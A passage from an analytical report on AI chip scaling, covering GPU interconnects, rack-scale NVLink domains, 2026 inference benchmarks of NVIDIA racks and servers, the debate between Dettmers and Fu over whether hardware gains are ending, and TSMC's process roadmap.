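Each chip then has partial sums for all the tokens. With 8,192 numbers per token and two bytes per number, each chip's partial sums take up 134 megabytes. Each chip computes one eighth of the totals. It sends the other seven eighths of its partial sums to the chips computing those totals, and later sends its finished eighth to each of the seven others. Each chip therefore sends 1.75 × 134 = 235 megabytes. This happens twice per layer, for a total of 470 megabytes.

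| Link | Speed each way | Computing | Communicating | Share of time spent computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVLink (NVIDIA's fast link) | 900 GB/s | 0.78 ms | 0.52 ms | 60% |
| Network between servers | 50 GB/s | 0.78 ms | 9.4 ms | 8% |

Processing more tokens at once would not help, since computation and communication time would grow in the same proportion. Programmers can overlap some of the communication with computation by working on one part of the data while another is in transit. With perfect overlap, the chips on NVLink would never wait for data, but those on the network would still be idle 92% of the time. Without overlap, doubling the arithmetic speed would make the layer 1.43 times as fast on NVLink but only 1.04 times as fast on the network.

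When links are slow, adding chips can slow a model down. *Understanding and Improving Communication Performance in Multi-node LLM Inference* (2025) reports tests on the Perlmutter supercomputer in which Llama 3.1 70B took longer to answer a batch of prompts as the number of GPUs increased.

Decode sends much less data per step, but every exchange has a fixed delay that extra bandwidth can't remove. DeepSeek R1 needs about 120 exchanges per token. A delay of 20 microseconds per exchange would add 2.4 milliseconds per token and limit each user to about 417 tokens per second, even with infinitely fast chips.

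### From PCIe to the 72-chip rack

PCIe is the standard connection between a computer's processor and its other components. PCIe bandwidth on AI chips rose only from 32 gigabytes per second in 2011 to 128 in 2023, according to Epoch AI. NVLink connects GPUs directly to one another, and on the H100 it reached 900 gigabytes per second, seven times as much as PCIe.

All these figures are totals for both directions. Patel and colleagues point out that network engineers normally count only one direction. The next table also uses one-direction figures.

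| System | Chips in the domain | Link speed per chip, each way | Pooled HBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 server, 2020 | 8 | 300 GB/s | 0.64 TB |
| H100 server, 2022 | 8 | 450 GB/s | 0.64 TB |
| B200 server, 2024 | 8 | 900 GB/s | 1.5 TB |
| GB200 NVL72 rack, 2024 | 72 | 900 GB/s | 13.8 TB |
| GB300 NVL72 rack, 2025 | 72 | 900 GB/s | 20.7 TB |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 rack, 2026 | 72 | 1,500 GB/s (1,800 before NVIDIA's revision) | 20.7 TB |
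| Google TPU7x pod, 2025 | 9,216 | 600 GB/s | 1,900 TB |

NVLink's speed per chip rose fivefold between the A100 and Rubin, or about 31% a year. At the speed NVIDIA first listed for Rubin, the increase would have been sixfold, or 35% a year. Every generation except Blackwell Ultra brought an improvement. The size of the domain changed only once. The GB200 rack contains the same kind of chip as the B200 server, but its nine trays of switches let all 72 GPUs exchange data at full NVLink speed. A B200 that needs data from outside its server has to use the network, which is 18 times slower. (SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on Kimi K2.5* puts the gap at 36 times, because it compares NVLink's speed in both directions with the network's speed in one.)

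Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026) note in *Vera Rubin* that Google had rack-sized domains before NVIDIA did. Google's TPU pods mostly do without switches, instead linking each chip directly to its neighbours in a grid whose opposite edges are also connected. In a block of 4×4×4 chips, a message needs at most six hops to reach any other chip. This design makes very large domains affordable, but messages between distant chips take up bandwidth on every link along the way. It suits tensor parallelism, in which chips can pass data around a ring of neighbours, better than expert parallelism, in which any chip may need to reach any other. The pod's 9,216 chips are therefore less tightly connected than the 72 in NVIDIA's rack. However, messages between neighbouring TPUs arrive quickly. Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?*, put the delay of Blackwell's NVLink at several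 times that of Google's links.

### The argument that the rack is a one-time gain

Some AI forecasters argue that NVIDIA can't repeat the gain from Blackwell's rack, which came from replacing eight-chip domains that had become too small for the largest models and their KV caches. Once a domain holds the whole model with room to spare, making the domain larger helps much less. Dettmers, who co-wrote the study of 4-bit precision, expects rack-level gains to end in 2026 or 2027.

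A simple formula supports this. If n chips with M gigabytes each share one copy of a model whose weights take up W gigabytes, the memory left on each chip for caches is:

M − W / n

This cannot exceed M. Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, takes up about 1,488 gigabytes in MXFP4. The table's figures are for chips with 288 gigabytes of memory, such as the B300 and Rubin.

| Chips in the domain | Room per chip, Kimi K3 | Room per chip, model ten times as large |
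|---|---|---|
| 8 | 102 GB | does not fit |
| 72 | 267 GB | 81 GB |
| 144 | 278 GB | 185 GB |
| No limit | 288 GB | 288 GB |

For Kimi K3, expanding the domain from 8 chips to 72 leaves 2.6 times as much room for caches, but doubling it to 144 adds only 4%. For a model ten times as large, that doubling would increase the room for caches by a factor of 2.3. The gain is thus one-time for a model of a given size, but it could recur if developers keep making models larger.

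A model also doesn't have to fit into one domain. DeepSeek ran decode for its V3 model on groups of 320 GPUs in ordinary eight-GPU servers. Good software can reduce the handicap of small domains, so comparing memory alone overstates the rack's advantage.

### Servers and racks in 2026 tests

The best direct test is SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on DeepSeek R1 670B*, which uses the same chip in both systems and gives results from May 2026 in FP4. Operators can serve many users slowly or a few users quickly, so the comparison depends on the speed each user gets.

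| Tokens per second for each user | Rack, tokens per second per GPU | Server, tokens per second per GPU | Rack relative to server |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 14,125 | 12,292 | 1.15× |
| 75 | 9,379 | 6,968 | 1.35× |
| 100 | 6,781 | 3,047 | 2.23× |
| 125 | 4,130 | 941 | 4.39× |
| 150 | 1,922 | 583 | 3.30× |
| 200 | 432 | 332 | 1.30× |
| 275 | 103 | 126 | 0.82× |

R1's weights take up less than 400 gigabytes in FP4, so they fit easily into one B200 server. The rack still had a large advantage at medium speeds, so its advantage can't come only from fitting the model into one domain. Each expert layer in R1 has 256 experts to choose from, so a group of eight chips holds 32 per chip and a group of 32 chips holds eight per chip. In the larger group, each chip reads fewer weights per step and uses each of them for more users. Unlike the network, NVLink is fast enough for most of the extra communication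 to finish while the chips are doing arithmetic.

At the highest speeds, each group serves so few users that both systems did best with groups of eight GPUs, so the rack's ability to link more than eight goes unused. At 25 tokens per second, batches are probably large enough for the server, like the rack, to use its weights efficiently. The rack also costs 13% more per GPU-hour, so its cost per token at that speed is almost the same as the server's.

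Results for other models vary widely:

| Model | Parameters | Chips in server / rack | Rack's output per chip relative to server |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M3 | 0.43 trillion | B200 / GB300 | 0.95–1.34× |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.67 trillion | B200 / GB200 | 0.82–4.39× |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | B200 / GB200 | 3.13× at about 30 tokens per second |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | B200 / GB200 | 0.87–1.80× |
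| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | B300 / GB300 | about 3.3–4.7× |

The largest model, Kimi K3, benefits from the rack throughout the tested range, as the memory formula would suggest. Its row uses the costs per token in SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T — B300 vs GB300 NVL72 performance per dollar*, where the rack is 70 to 79% cheaper. Smaller models show no clear trend. The Kimi K2.5 figure probably favors the rack, which ran prefill and decode on separate chips while the server did not. In SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T — B200 vs GB200 NVL72*, the server is 14% ahead at 110 tokens per second, and the rack is 80% ahead at 169. According to the same page, some comparisons are unfair because the benchmark divides output by only one of the two groups of chips when a system separates prefill and decode.

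Software explains part of the variation. For MiniMax M3 at 159 tokens per second, SemiAnalysis lists a cost per million tokens of $0.014 on the server and $0.020 on the rack. Its *MiniMax M3 on AgentX* attributes the rack's higher cost to the program that distributes requests and to a lack of well-tuned code for large groups of chips.

Better software can greatly increase a rack's throughput, as results for Kimi K3 show. In August 2026, the GB300 rack produced 8,047 tokens per second per GPU at 50 tokens per second for each user, only 32% more than the B300 server, according to SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for Kimi K3*. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T — B200 vs GB300 NVL72* later reported 19,064 tokens per second per GPU for the same rack, at a more demanding 72 tokens per second for each user. Early tests can therefore understate the benefit of a large domain.

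Memory per chip can matter more than the size of the domain. In August, the B300 server ran Kimi K3 more cheaply than the GB200 rack at all three speeds in SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T · Performance per Dollar*. At one of those speeds, it cost $0.109 per million tokens, against $0.123 for the rack. In SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Research*, the GB300 rack delivered 2.31 times the performance per dollar of the GB200 rack on DeepSeek V4 Pro at medium speeds. Both racks have 72 chips, but the GB300 rack has 50% more memory. Its faster FP4 arithmetic may also explain some of the gain.

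For a single user, a large domain may not help. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* describes TileRT, a program that avoids the pauses between the many small steps of decoding. With it, one eight-GPU B200 server running the model GLM-5 generated 340 tokens per second, compared with 181 for the best result on a GB300 rack with conventional software.

### What a still larger domain would add

None of these tests includes a domain of more than 72 NVIDIA chips, so they offer only a hint about whether larger domains would help. The widest decode groups spanned 32 chips for DeepSeek R1 and 16 for Kimi K2.5, both fewer than the current rack links together.

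Simulations also suggest diminishing returns from larger domains and faster links. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026) simulates a DeepSeek model with 236 billion parameters on 256 GPUs. With domains of four chips and links of 300 gigabytes per second, 53% of the communication overlaps with arithmetic. That share rises to 79% with domains of 32 chips and links of 1,800 gigabytes per second, but only to 81% with 128 chips and 3,600 gigabytes per second.

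Chips that share a calculation also lose time waiting, because they can't finish an exchange until the slowest one has contributed. If each chip had a 5% chance of running late at a given step, all of them would be on time 66% of the time in a group of eight but only 2.5% of the time in a group of 72. Devraj, Bowen and Singh (2026), in *The Cost of Synchronization in GPU Scale-Up Domains*, measured about 300,000 such exchanges in training. In eight-GPU domains, chips could spend nearly 40% of their tensor-parallel communication time waiting for the slowest one. Most of the delay came from small differences in how long identical matrix multiplications took. Holding the clock speed constant reduced these differences but slowed training by up to 14%.

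Faster links don't shorten this wait. In a model Devraj and colleagues fitted to their data, doubling the link speed from 3.6 to 7.2 terabytes per second saves as much communication time as going from 72 to 144 GPUs adds. They conclude that designers should connect fewer GPUs with more bandwidth each. Their conclusion applies mainly to work that spans the whole domain, and an operator can divide a large domain into smaller groups. *Beyond the Buzz* (2025), for example, reports that larger NVLink domains consistently helped services that run prefill and decode on separate chips.

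Racks can also keep improving without adding chips. Vera Rubin NVL72 still has 72 chips, but Ibarra and colleagues calculate that it produces about twice as many tokens per megawatt as the GB300 rack on DeepSeek R1 at up to 100 tokens per second for each user, and about four times as many at 200. They use measurements by the cloud company CoreWeave on a pre-production rack. CoreWeave advertises a tenfold gain, but it compares against a GB200 rack with software from 2025. In NVIDIA's table of results from the industry benchmark MLPerf, Rubin's output per GPU on the same model is 1.75 times the GB300's. These gains come from faster chips, memory and links.

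The forecasters' claim therefore holds up fairly well for today's models. It would fail if developers started serving models several times the size of Kimi K3.

### Two or more dies in one package

Putting more dies into one package is a separate source of gains, although it also lets fast links connect more silicon. Dally counts Blackwell's second die as a factor of 2 in his breakdown, but each die is only slightly faster than an H100.

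| | H100 | B200 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dies | 1 | 2 | 2× |
| Dense FP16 per GPU | 990 TFLOPS | 2,200 TFLOPS | 2.2× |
| Dense FP16 per die | 990 TFLOPS | 1,100 TFLOPS | 1.1× |
| Power | 700 W | 1,200 W | 1.7× |
| Dense FP16 per watt | 1.4 TFLOPS | 1.8 TFLOPS | 1.3× |

The manufacturer also has to make, test and package twice as many large dies, so the cost of silicon per operation hardly falls. The main advantage of putting two dies in one package is faster communication. Blackwell's two dies exchange 10 terabytes per second, over five times NVLink's 1.8 terabytes per second in both directions combined, so data that would otherwise cross NVLink can stay inside the package.

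NVIDIA's 2025 plans for Rubin Ultra followed the same pattern. Patel and colleagues list 50 PFLOPS in FP4 for Rubin's two dies and 100 for Rubin Ultra's four, or 25 per die in both cases. Rubin also moves the circuits for its links onto separate small dies. Patel and colleagues estimate that this frees 20 to 30% of the area on the main dies for arithmetic, a gain that NVIDIA can make only once.

Counting dies as GPUs can make a new system look larger than it is. In 2025, NVIDIA announced that it would count this way starting with Rubin, so the Rubin rack became "NVL144" although it had 72 packages, just like the GB200 NVL72. NVIDIA has since returned to the name NVL72. The planned Rubin Ultra rack was called "NVL576", for 144 packages with four dies each. It would have twice as many packages and four times as many dies as the GB200 NVL72, although the number in its name is eight times as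 large.

### Copper and optical links

NVIDIA's scale-up domain has stayed within one rack largely because it uses copper. Electrical signals fade as they travel along a wire, and fade faster at higher data rates. Each pair of wires in a Blackwell rack carries about 200 gigabits per second, and at that rate an ordinary copper cable works over only one or two metres. Each GPU needs 72 pairs for its 1.8 terabytes per second, so the rack's 72 GPUs need 5,184.

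Packing so many connections into a small space is difficult. Ibarra and colleagues report that the copper backplane, which connects the GPUs to the switches, caused many reliability problems in the first GB200 racks. For Rubin Ultra's denser rack, NVIDIA planned to replace the backplane's cables with a circuit board, partly because the cables would be hard to fit.

Light can travel much farther through glass fibre than an electrical signal can through copper before losing much strength. In a conventional optical link, the signal first crosses the circuit board on copper to a separate module, which converts it to light. Both steps take power. With co-packaged optics, the converter sits in the same package as the chip, so the electrical path shrinks to a few millimetres or centimetres. This saves power and would let a domain extend over many racks at close to NVLink speed. It would not shorten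 the wait for the slowest chip, and a model that already fits on 72 chips would gain little from the extra reach.

Google already uses optical links between the racks of a TPU pod, but these links use separate optical modules. In March 2025, NVIDIA announced switches with co-packaged optics for the slower network between scale-up domains. Within a domain, its 2026 Vera Rubin NVL72 racks still rely on copper. In November 2026, Xu and colleagues listed the physical links and switches of scale-up domains among the open problems in the field.

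## The argument that the gains are nearly used up

Dettmers's forecast about racks is part of his broader argument that AI chips have almost stopped improving. At a fixed 16-bit precision, NVIDIA's chips have gained little speed per dollar since 2024. But the Rubin GPU, which came out after he made the argument, is far faster than its predecessor in lower-precision formats. The remaining room for improvement also depends on how well software uses the chips.

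### Dettmers's five premises

Dettmers (2025), in *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, makes a claim about hardware that can be laid out in five premises:

1. The performance per cost of GPUs peaked around 2018.
2. After that, GPUs improved through one-off features: 16-bit precision, matrix units, HBM, the Tensor Memory Accelerator, 8-bit precision and 4-bit precision.
3. The list has ended, and the last generation with significant improvements is already here.
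4. Any further change is a trade-off. Designers can save memory by computing less efficiently, or compute faster by using more memory.
5. Improvements to whole racks still matter, but they will run out in 2026 or 2027.

Moving data is harder to improve than arithmetic. Smaller transistors reduce the chip area and energy needed for multiplication, but the numbers still have to travel to the multipliers, and larger memories are slower because data has to travel farther. Dettmers writes that a designer could easily put 10 exaflops on a chip, but that memory could not keep it supplied. With Rubin's memory bandwidth, such a chip would have to perform about 520,000 operations on every byte it fetched to stay busy, compared with about 1,800 for Rubin itself in FP4.

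Dettmers bases the third premise partly on his own research on the best number of bits per weight. In *My Journey Towards Coding Agents*, Dettmers (2026) adds that Blackwell implements those findings in hardware, and that he left the field in 2024 partly because such research was reaching diminishing returns. His study covered the weights of models that had already been trained. Later researchers used fewer bits by training models to work at lower precision, but so far this has not made the arithmetic faster.

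The dates in the second premise don't fit the first. NVIDIA's data-centre chips gained 16-bit arithmetic and HBM in 2016 and matrix units in 2017, so half the listed features were on sale before performance per cost supposedly peaked in 2018. Only the Tensor Memory Accelerator, FP8 and FP4 came later. This doesn't refute the claim that the features were one-off, but it makes 2018 an odd cutoff.

### Sixteen-bit speed from the V100 to Rubin

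The V100 of 2017 is a good baseline for testing the first premise because it already had the three early features. Comparing later chips with it in dense 16-bit arithmetic leaves out the gains from FP8 and FP4, and the Tensor Memory Accelerator doesn't affect peak throughput. The remaining gains are roughly those that Dettmers's list doesn't explain, though they also include gains from larger matrix units.

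| GPU | TFLOPS per chip | TFLOPS per die | Power limit | TFLOPS per watt | Speed per dollar (V100 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100, 2017 | 125 | 125 | 300 W | 0.42 | 1 |
| A100, 2020 | 312 | 312 | 400 W | 0.78 | 1.4 |
| H100, 2022 | 990 | 990 | 700 W | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| B200 (GB200 rack), 2024 | 2,500 | 1,250 | 1,200 W | 2.1 | 4.8 |
| B300 (GB300 rack), 2025 | 2,500 | 1,250 | 1,400 W | 1.8 | 3.9 |
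| Rubin, 2026 | 4,000 | 2,000 | 2,300 W | 1.7 | 4.3 |

(The B200 in the GB200 rack has a slightly higher rating than the server version in earlier tables.)

Every entry in the last column after the V100 is an estimate, because NVIDIA seldom publishes prices. The estimates are based on a price rise of 22.7% a year until 2025, the trend that Del Sozzo and colleagues find for the top chip of each year. Rubin's price is set 45% above the B300's, because Chu and colleagues estimate that the Rubin rack costs about that much more per GPU than the GB300 rack. Rubin then costs 7.4 times as much as the V100. As a check, the same trend gives a 6.3-fold rise from the P100 to the B300, compared with 5.5-fold in Epoch AI's data, where some launch prices are filled in from news coverage and price archives. The prices are not adjusted for inflation, so the real gain per dollar is somewhat larger.

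By this estimate, speed per dollar nearly tripled between the V100 and the H100, so it did not peak in 2018. It may have levelled off in 2024. The last three rows differ by less than the likely error in the prices.

Growth in speed per die has slowed too, from 51% a year between the V100 and the H100 to 19% a year between the H100 and Rubin. Over the same periods, growth in speed per watt fell from 28% to 5% a year. For comparison, Del Sozzo and colleagues find that 16-bit speed per watt for top chips grew 55% a year from 2007 to 2025, a period that includes the arrival of matrix units.

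The 5% figure is probably too pessimistic. Chu and colleagues say NVIDIA claims the same peak clock speed for Rubin's more efficient 1,800-watt setting. If so, Rubin reaches 2.2 TFLOPS per watt, and efficiency has grown 12% a year since the H100. The power limit also has to cover the heaviest work in short formats, so a chip doing only 16-bit arithmetic may stay well below it. But peak ratings assume a boosted clock speed that chips can't sustain for long.

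NVIDIA also chose to let 16-bit speed fall behind. Chu and colleagues break down Rubin's FP4 rating, which is 3.5 times that of the GB200's chips:

1.4 (more multiprocessors) × 2 (wider matrix units) × 1.25 (faster clock) = 3.5

The wider matrix units help only in FP4 and FP8. Without them, the product of the remaining factors is 1.75, and the 16-bit rating rose slightly less, by a factor of 1.6. The slowdown at 16 bits is therefore weak evidence that engineers had run out of ways to use more transistors, because they used them for other formats.

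### What counts as improvement

Whether the first premise is true depends on whether gains from matrix units and shorter formats count. The next table compares the V100 with Rubin in three ways, using the same estimated prices.

| What counts | V100 | Rubin | Gain per chip | Gain per dollar | Per dollar, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary FP32 cores only | 15.7 TFLOPS | 130 TFLOPS | 8.3× | 1.1× | 1% |
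| Matrix units, 16-bit | 125 TFLOPS | 4,000 TFLOPS | 32× | 4.3× | 18% |
| Matrix units, shortest format | 125 TFLOPS (FP16) | 35,000 TFLOPS (FP4) | 280× | 38× | 50% |

Dettmers is right if only ordinary cores are counted, because a dollar buys hardly more speed from them than it did in 2017. But designers used space for matrix units that could have held more ordinary cores, so the top row understates what better manufacturing made possible. The bottom row is closest to what a company gets if its models work well in FP4.

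The middle row is the most useful for a forecast, although it includes some growth in the matrix units. Each multiprocessor in the V100 completed 512 multiply-adds per clock cycle at 16-bit precision, and each one in Rubin completes about 4,096. This eightfold increase took several generations to arrive, which counts against treating it as part of the one-off gain from matrix units. Smaller transistors made much of the room for it, and further shrinking could make more.

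### New features on Rubin

Rubin's FP8 speed is 3.5 times Blackwell's, even though Rubin has no shorter number format. An FP8 number takes up eight bits on both chips, so the gain did not increase the memory footprint. If the one-off features had ended with FP4, Rubin should have brought only trade-offs. The fourth premise is therefore wrong about memory and speed, though the gain did come with higher power use and a higher price.

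Rubin also has at least two features missing from Dettmers's list. One is two-way signalling on the copper links between GPUs. Each pair of wires in Blackwell's racks carries data in one direction, whereas in Rubin's both ends send at once and the signals add up on the wire. If one end sends a 1 and the other a 3, the wire carries a 4, and the first end subtracts its own 1 to recover the 3. Chu and colleagues explain that this doubles the data rate of each pair, from 224 to 448 gigabits per second, without adding to the roughly 5,000 cables in the rack. NVIDIA has since lowered the speed of the links, so the gain over Blackwell is 1.7-fold. This is a one-time gain because a wire has only two directions.

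The other new feature is adaptive compression, the method behind Rubin's sparse rating. Chu and colleagues say programmers "basically ignored" the fixed pattern of zeros that it replaces, because the pattern reduced accuracy. AMD dropped support for the pattern in its short block-scaled formats to save chip area. The new method can raise Rubin's FP4 speed by a factor of at most 1.43, and only if the data contain enough zeros, which many engineers doubt.

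Rubin's short-format circuits may also help with longer formats. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin achieves 40 million times more compute in 10 years* lists 200 TFLOPS for FP64 matrix multiplication, six times the chip's ordinary FP64 rating of 33. The higher figure probably comes from software that builds each long multiplication out of many short ones. This matters for scientific simulation but does little for AI.

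The list was therefore incomplete in December 2025, but the two new features can provide only limited gains. Rubin's largest improvement, doubling the width of its matrix units, extends two items already on the list.

### Fu's reply about unused capacity

Dan Fu answered Dettmers a week later. Fu is a computer scientist at the University of California San Diego and leads work on kernels, the small programs that run on GPUs, at the cloud company Together AI. According to the summary in Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), he argued that leading training runs often achieve only about 20% utilisation and inference often only single digits. Developers could gain more, he said, from better software and from training in FP4. He also argued that existing models reflected older hardware, because the largest clusters of new chips had not yet produced any models. The two debated the question in January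 2026 on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), where Dettmers again stressed memory movement and Fu stressed utilisation.

Fu is right that 20% utilization leaves a lot of room for improvement, but reaching 100% would make training five times as fast, and no further gain is possible on the same chip in the same format. The usual limit for matrix multiplication under good conditions is 80–85%, which reduces the gain to about fourfold. If developers reached that limit over five years, training speed would rise 32% a year and then level off, so this is also a one-time gain by the definition used for hardware.

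Some of the headroom also comes from higher peak ratings. Suppose a training run achieves 20% of Rubin's 16-bit peak, or 0.8 PFLOPS. The developer switches to FP4 and the run becomes twice as fast, about the best speedup in Hu's tests. It now achieves 1.6 PFLOPS, which is less than 5% of the FP4 peak of 35 PFLOPS. On paper, the remaining headroom has grown from 5-fold to 22-fold, although the developer has already used half of the easily available gain. Low utilisation can therefore mean either that the software is poor or that the peak is higher than the rest of the chip can support.

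Low utilisation in inference often has little to do with poor software. In the earlier example of a 70-billion-parameter model in FP8, one Rubin GPU serves 133 users and generates 8,870 tokens per second. Each token takes 140 billion operations, so the chip performs 1.24 PFLOPS, or 7% of its FP8 peak. The example assumes that the memory never stops delivering data, so even perfect software would reach only this 7%. Developers can do better only by fetching fewer bytes per token, for example with shorter caches or by checking several drafted tokens at once. Fu's numbers fit Dettmers's argument about memory rather well on this point.

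The point about older hardware is also correct, but it concerns timing. If a developer moves from 100,000 H100s to 400,000 of the chips in GB200 racks, total 16-bit throughput rises tenfold, but a factor of 4 comes from buying more chips and only 2.5 from the chips themselves. Models would keep improving for a while after chips stopped improving, because developers take time to install new hardware and train on it. This is compatible with Dettmers's claim that the chips are near their limit.

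### How much FP4 adds to training

FP4 training is the part of Fu's reply that bears most directly on Rubin. Some AI forecasters tried in 2025 to estimate what the chip would add to pretraining, the first and usually longest phase of training. If pretraining had to stay in BF16, they expected about twice the speed per die, mainly from the move to a 3 nm process. They expected far more if developers could move from FP8 on GB200 racks to FP4 on a planned Rubin rack that also held 144 Rubin CPX chips:

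- GB200 rack in FP8: 72 × 5 = 360 PFLOPS
- Rubin rack with CPX in FP4: 72 × 25 + 144 × 15 = 3,960 PFLOPS

This is an 11-fold increase. They guessed that the rack would cost 1.5 times as much, which gives 7.3 times the speed per dollar. That is 3.7 times what better manufacturing alone would have brought.

The shipped Rubin is faster than Chu and colleagues assumed, with 35 PFLOPS in dense FP4 instead of 25. But NVIDIA dropped the combined rack, and they expected CPX to come only in racks of its own. An ordinary Rubin rack reaches 2,520 PFLOPS, seven times the GB200 rack's FP8 speed. The table gives the peak gain per GPU over the B300, with the same 45% cost increase as before.

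| Training format, before and after | B300 | Rubin | Gain per GPU | Gain per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 to BF16 | 2.5 PFLOPS | 4 PFLOPS | 1.6× | 1.1× |
| FP8 to FP8 | 5 PFLOPS | 17.5 PFLOPS | 3.5× | 2.4× |
| FP8 to FP4 | 5 PFLOPS | 35 PFLOPS | 7× | 4.8× |

A 3.5-fold gain, nearly two thirds of the sevenfold gain in logarithmic terms, does not require FP4. This part of Rubin's contribution to training is fairly safe because FP8 is already established. The final doubling, which depends on FP4, is much less certain. FP4 runs still end with slightly higher losses, and in practice they save far less time than the ratings suggest.

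NVIDIA projects that Rubin will need a quarter as many GPUs as the GB200 rack to train a mixture-of-experts model with 10 trillion parameters on 100 trillion tokens in one month. Rubin's FP8 and FP4 ratings are only 3.5 times those of the GB200's chips, so a fourfold gain within either format would also need higher utilisation. Faster memory and links could raise utilisation.

### Dally's case for further gains

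Dally expects Huang's law to continue even as the benefits of smaller transistors fade. He pointed to simpler number formats, more sparsity, and better circuits for memory and communication in Merritt's article for NVIDIA. He would presumably accept that each new idea yields a gain only once, but he argues that engineers will keep finding others.

The record since 2016 gives him some support:

| Generation | New sources of speed | Approximate nominal gain |
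|---|---|---|
| Pascal, 2016 | FP16 arithmetic; HBM | 2× arithmetic; 2.2× bandwidth |
| Volta, 2017 | Matrix units | 4× |
| Ampere, 2020 | Structured sparsity | 2×, rarely achieved |
| Hopper, 2022 | FP8 | 2× |
| Blackwell, 2024 | FP4; second die | 2× each |
| Rubin, 2026 | Wider matrix units for short formats; two-way links | 2× arithmetic; 1.7× link speed |

Every generation in the table brought something new, so anyone who declared the list complete after any of the first five would have been wrong. But six generations are a small sample, and they drew on a limited stock of ideas. Number formats account for three of the entries and can be halved at most twice more. Two of Dally's three suggestions, shorter formats and sparsity, also have foreseeable limits. His third, memory and communication circuits, is more promising because much of Rubin's real advantage seems to come from moving data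 faster.

### What Rubin delivered

Dettmers wrote that GPUs "will no longer improve meaningfully". By contrast, NVIDIA promised in January 2026 that Rubin would deliver five times the FP4 inference speed of the GB200's chips, 3.5 times the training speed and a tenth of the cost per token, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES*.

By December 2026, NVIDIA listed the Rubin rack as available, with the arithmetic ratings it had promised but the reduced memory and link speeds. The fivefold figure mixes sparse and dense ratings.

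The tenfold claim is harder to accept. *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Enters The Stage With A Monstrous 10x Uplift* (Mujtaba, 2026) reports 800,000 tokens per second for Vera Rubin racks and 80,000 for GB200 racks, both at 150 megawatts. At up to 140 kilowatts per 72-GPU rack, 150 megawatts could power about 77,000 of the older GPUs, so each would generate only about one token per second. The figures probably omit a unit, such as "per megawatt". The tenfold ratio could still be right for some very fast services.

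Measured gains over the GB300 rack are smaller but substantial. In MLPerf, Rubin's gain per GPU is 1.75-fold, but Rubin costs 45% more, so its gain per dollar is only 1.2-fold. Ibarra and colleagues analysed more favourable tests, in which output per megawatt doubled at ordinary speeds. A Rubin rack draws up to 220 kilowatts, about 1.6 times as much as a GB300 rack, so this doubling means roughly three times the output per GPU and twice the output per dollar. These two estimates of the gain per dollar are far apart, and the cost estimate behind them dates from February, before much of the rise in memory prices.

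Even the lower result is a real improvement within about a year, and it did not require a shorter number format. Dettmers's forecast was therefore wrong for inference in 2026. It was nearly right for anyone who needs 16-bit arithmetic, because Rubin offers only about 10% more 16-bit performance per dollar than the B300.

The date he predicted for the end of rack-level gains has not arrived. Rubin Ultra is the next chip that could test his prediction, and its price will matter as much as its speed. In *NVIDIA's Rubin Ultra Rack Estimated To Cost $21 Million*, Mujtaba (2026) reports an estimate of $21 million for a full rack.

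## What could replace these gains

Rubin is much faster than its predecessor without using a shorter number format, so chips can still improve after a one-time gain ends. But growth at the old rate needs new gains at regular intervals, and most of the candidates are also one-time gains. Smaller transistors are the main exception, but each reduction in size now improves chips less. Companies have kept total computing power growing quickly by buying many more chips.

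### Smaller transistors

TSMC, which makes Rubin on a 3 nm process, began production on its 2 nm process, N2, in late 2025. The table shows part of the roadmap that TSMC (2026) presented in April. The density figure for A14 comes from Silicon Semiconductor's *Unleashing the intelligence revolution*, and the one for A13 follows from TSMC's statement that it saves 6% of the area. (The A stands for ångström, a tenth of a nanometre, so A14 is nominally a 1.4 nm process.)

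| Process | Production | Compared with | Density | Power at the same speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2U | 2028 | N2P, an improved N2 | 1.02–1.03× | 8–10% lower |
| A14 | 2028 | N2 | 1.23× | up to 30% lower |
| A13 | 2029 | A14 | 1.06× | lower, no figure given |

Transistor density rises by about 31% over the four years from N2 to A13, or 7% a year, compared with 23% a year between the K20X and the H100. This slowdown matters because matrix units took up the space that denser transistors freed.

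Energy use looks better. Cutting power by 30% at the same speed gives 1.43 times as much work per watt, or 13% a year over the three years from N2 to A14. Dally estimated that manufacturing contributed 10% a year, also measured per watt. Gains from manufacturing would therefore continue at about their old pace if real chips get the full 30%.

The schedule may slip. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026) reports that A16, a process between N2 and A14, has already slipped to 2027. It also reports that TSMC has no plans to use High-NA EUV, the newest generation of chip-printing machines, before 2030. These machines can print finer lines, so TSMC has at least one tool left for later shrinks.

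TSMC's packages will grow much faster than its transistors shrink. Its largest packages now cover 5.5 times the area that printing equipment can expose at once. TSMC plans to raise this to 14 times in 2028, with room for about ten large processor dies and 20 HBM stacks. Such a package could hold five times as many processor dies as Rubin but only 2.5 times as many stacks, so each die would have two stacks instead of four. At Rubin's power per die, it would draw 11.5 kilowatts. As with Blackwell's second die, the extra dies would do little to improve speed per watt or per dollar.

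### Estimates of the physical limits

Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance*, from 2022, forecast that GPU progress would end between 2027 and 2035. It used data on 1,948 GPUs to predict speed in ordinary FP32 from process size and number of cores. In the model, transistors shrink until they reach a limit, most likely between 0.7 and 3 nm. Designers can then still add cores by building each one from fewer transistors, until that also reaches a limit. The median dates for these two limits are 2030 and 2033, and the fastest GPU reaches between 100 and 1,000 TFLOPS.

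Rubin's FP32 rating of 130 TFLOPS is already inside that range. But Rubin has two dies, and 65 TFLOPS per die is slightly less than the H100 had in 2022. By this measure, NVIDIA's data-centre dies stopped improving earlier than the model predicted, because NVIDIA used the new transistors for matrix units and not because of physical limits. The H100 has about 4.7 million transistors for every ordinary core, nearly twice the lowest ratio Epoch AI had found among machine-learning chips, whereas the model predicted that this ratio would fall.

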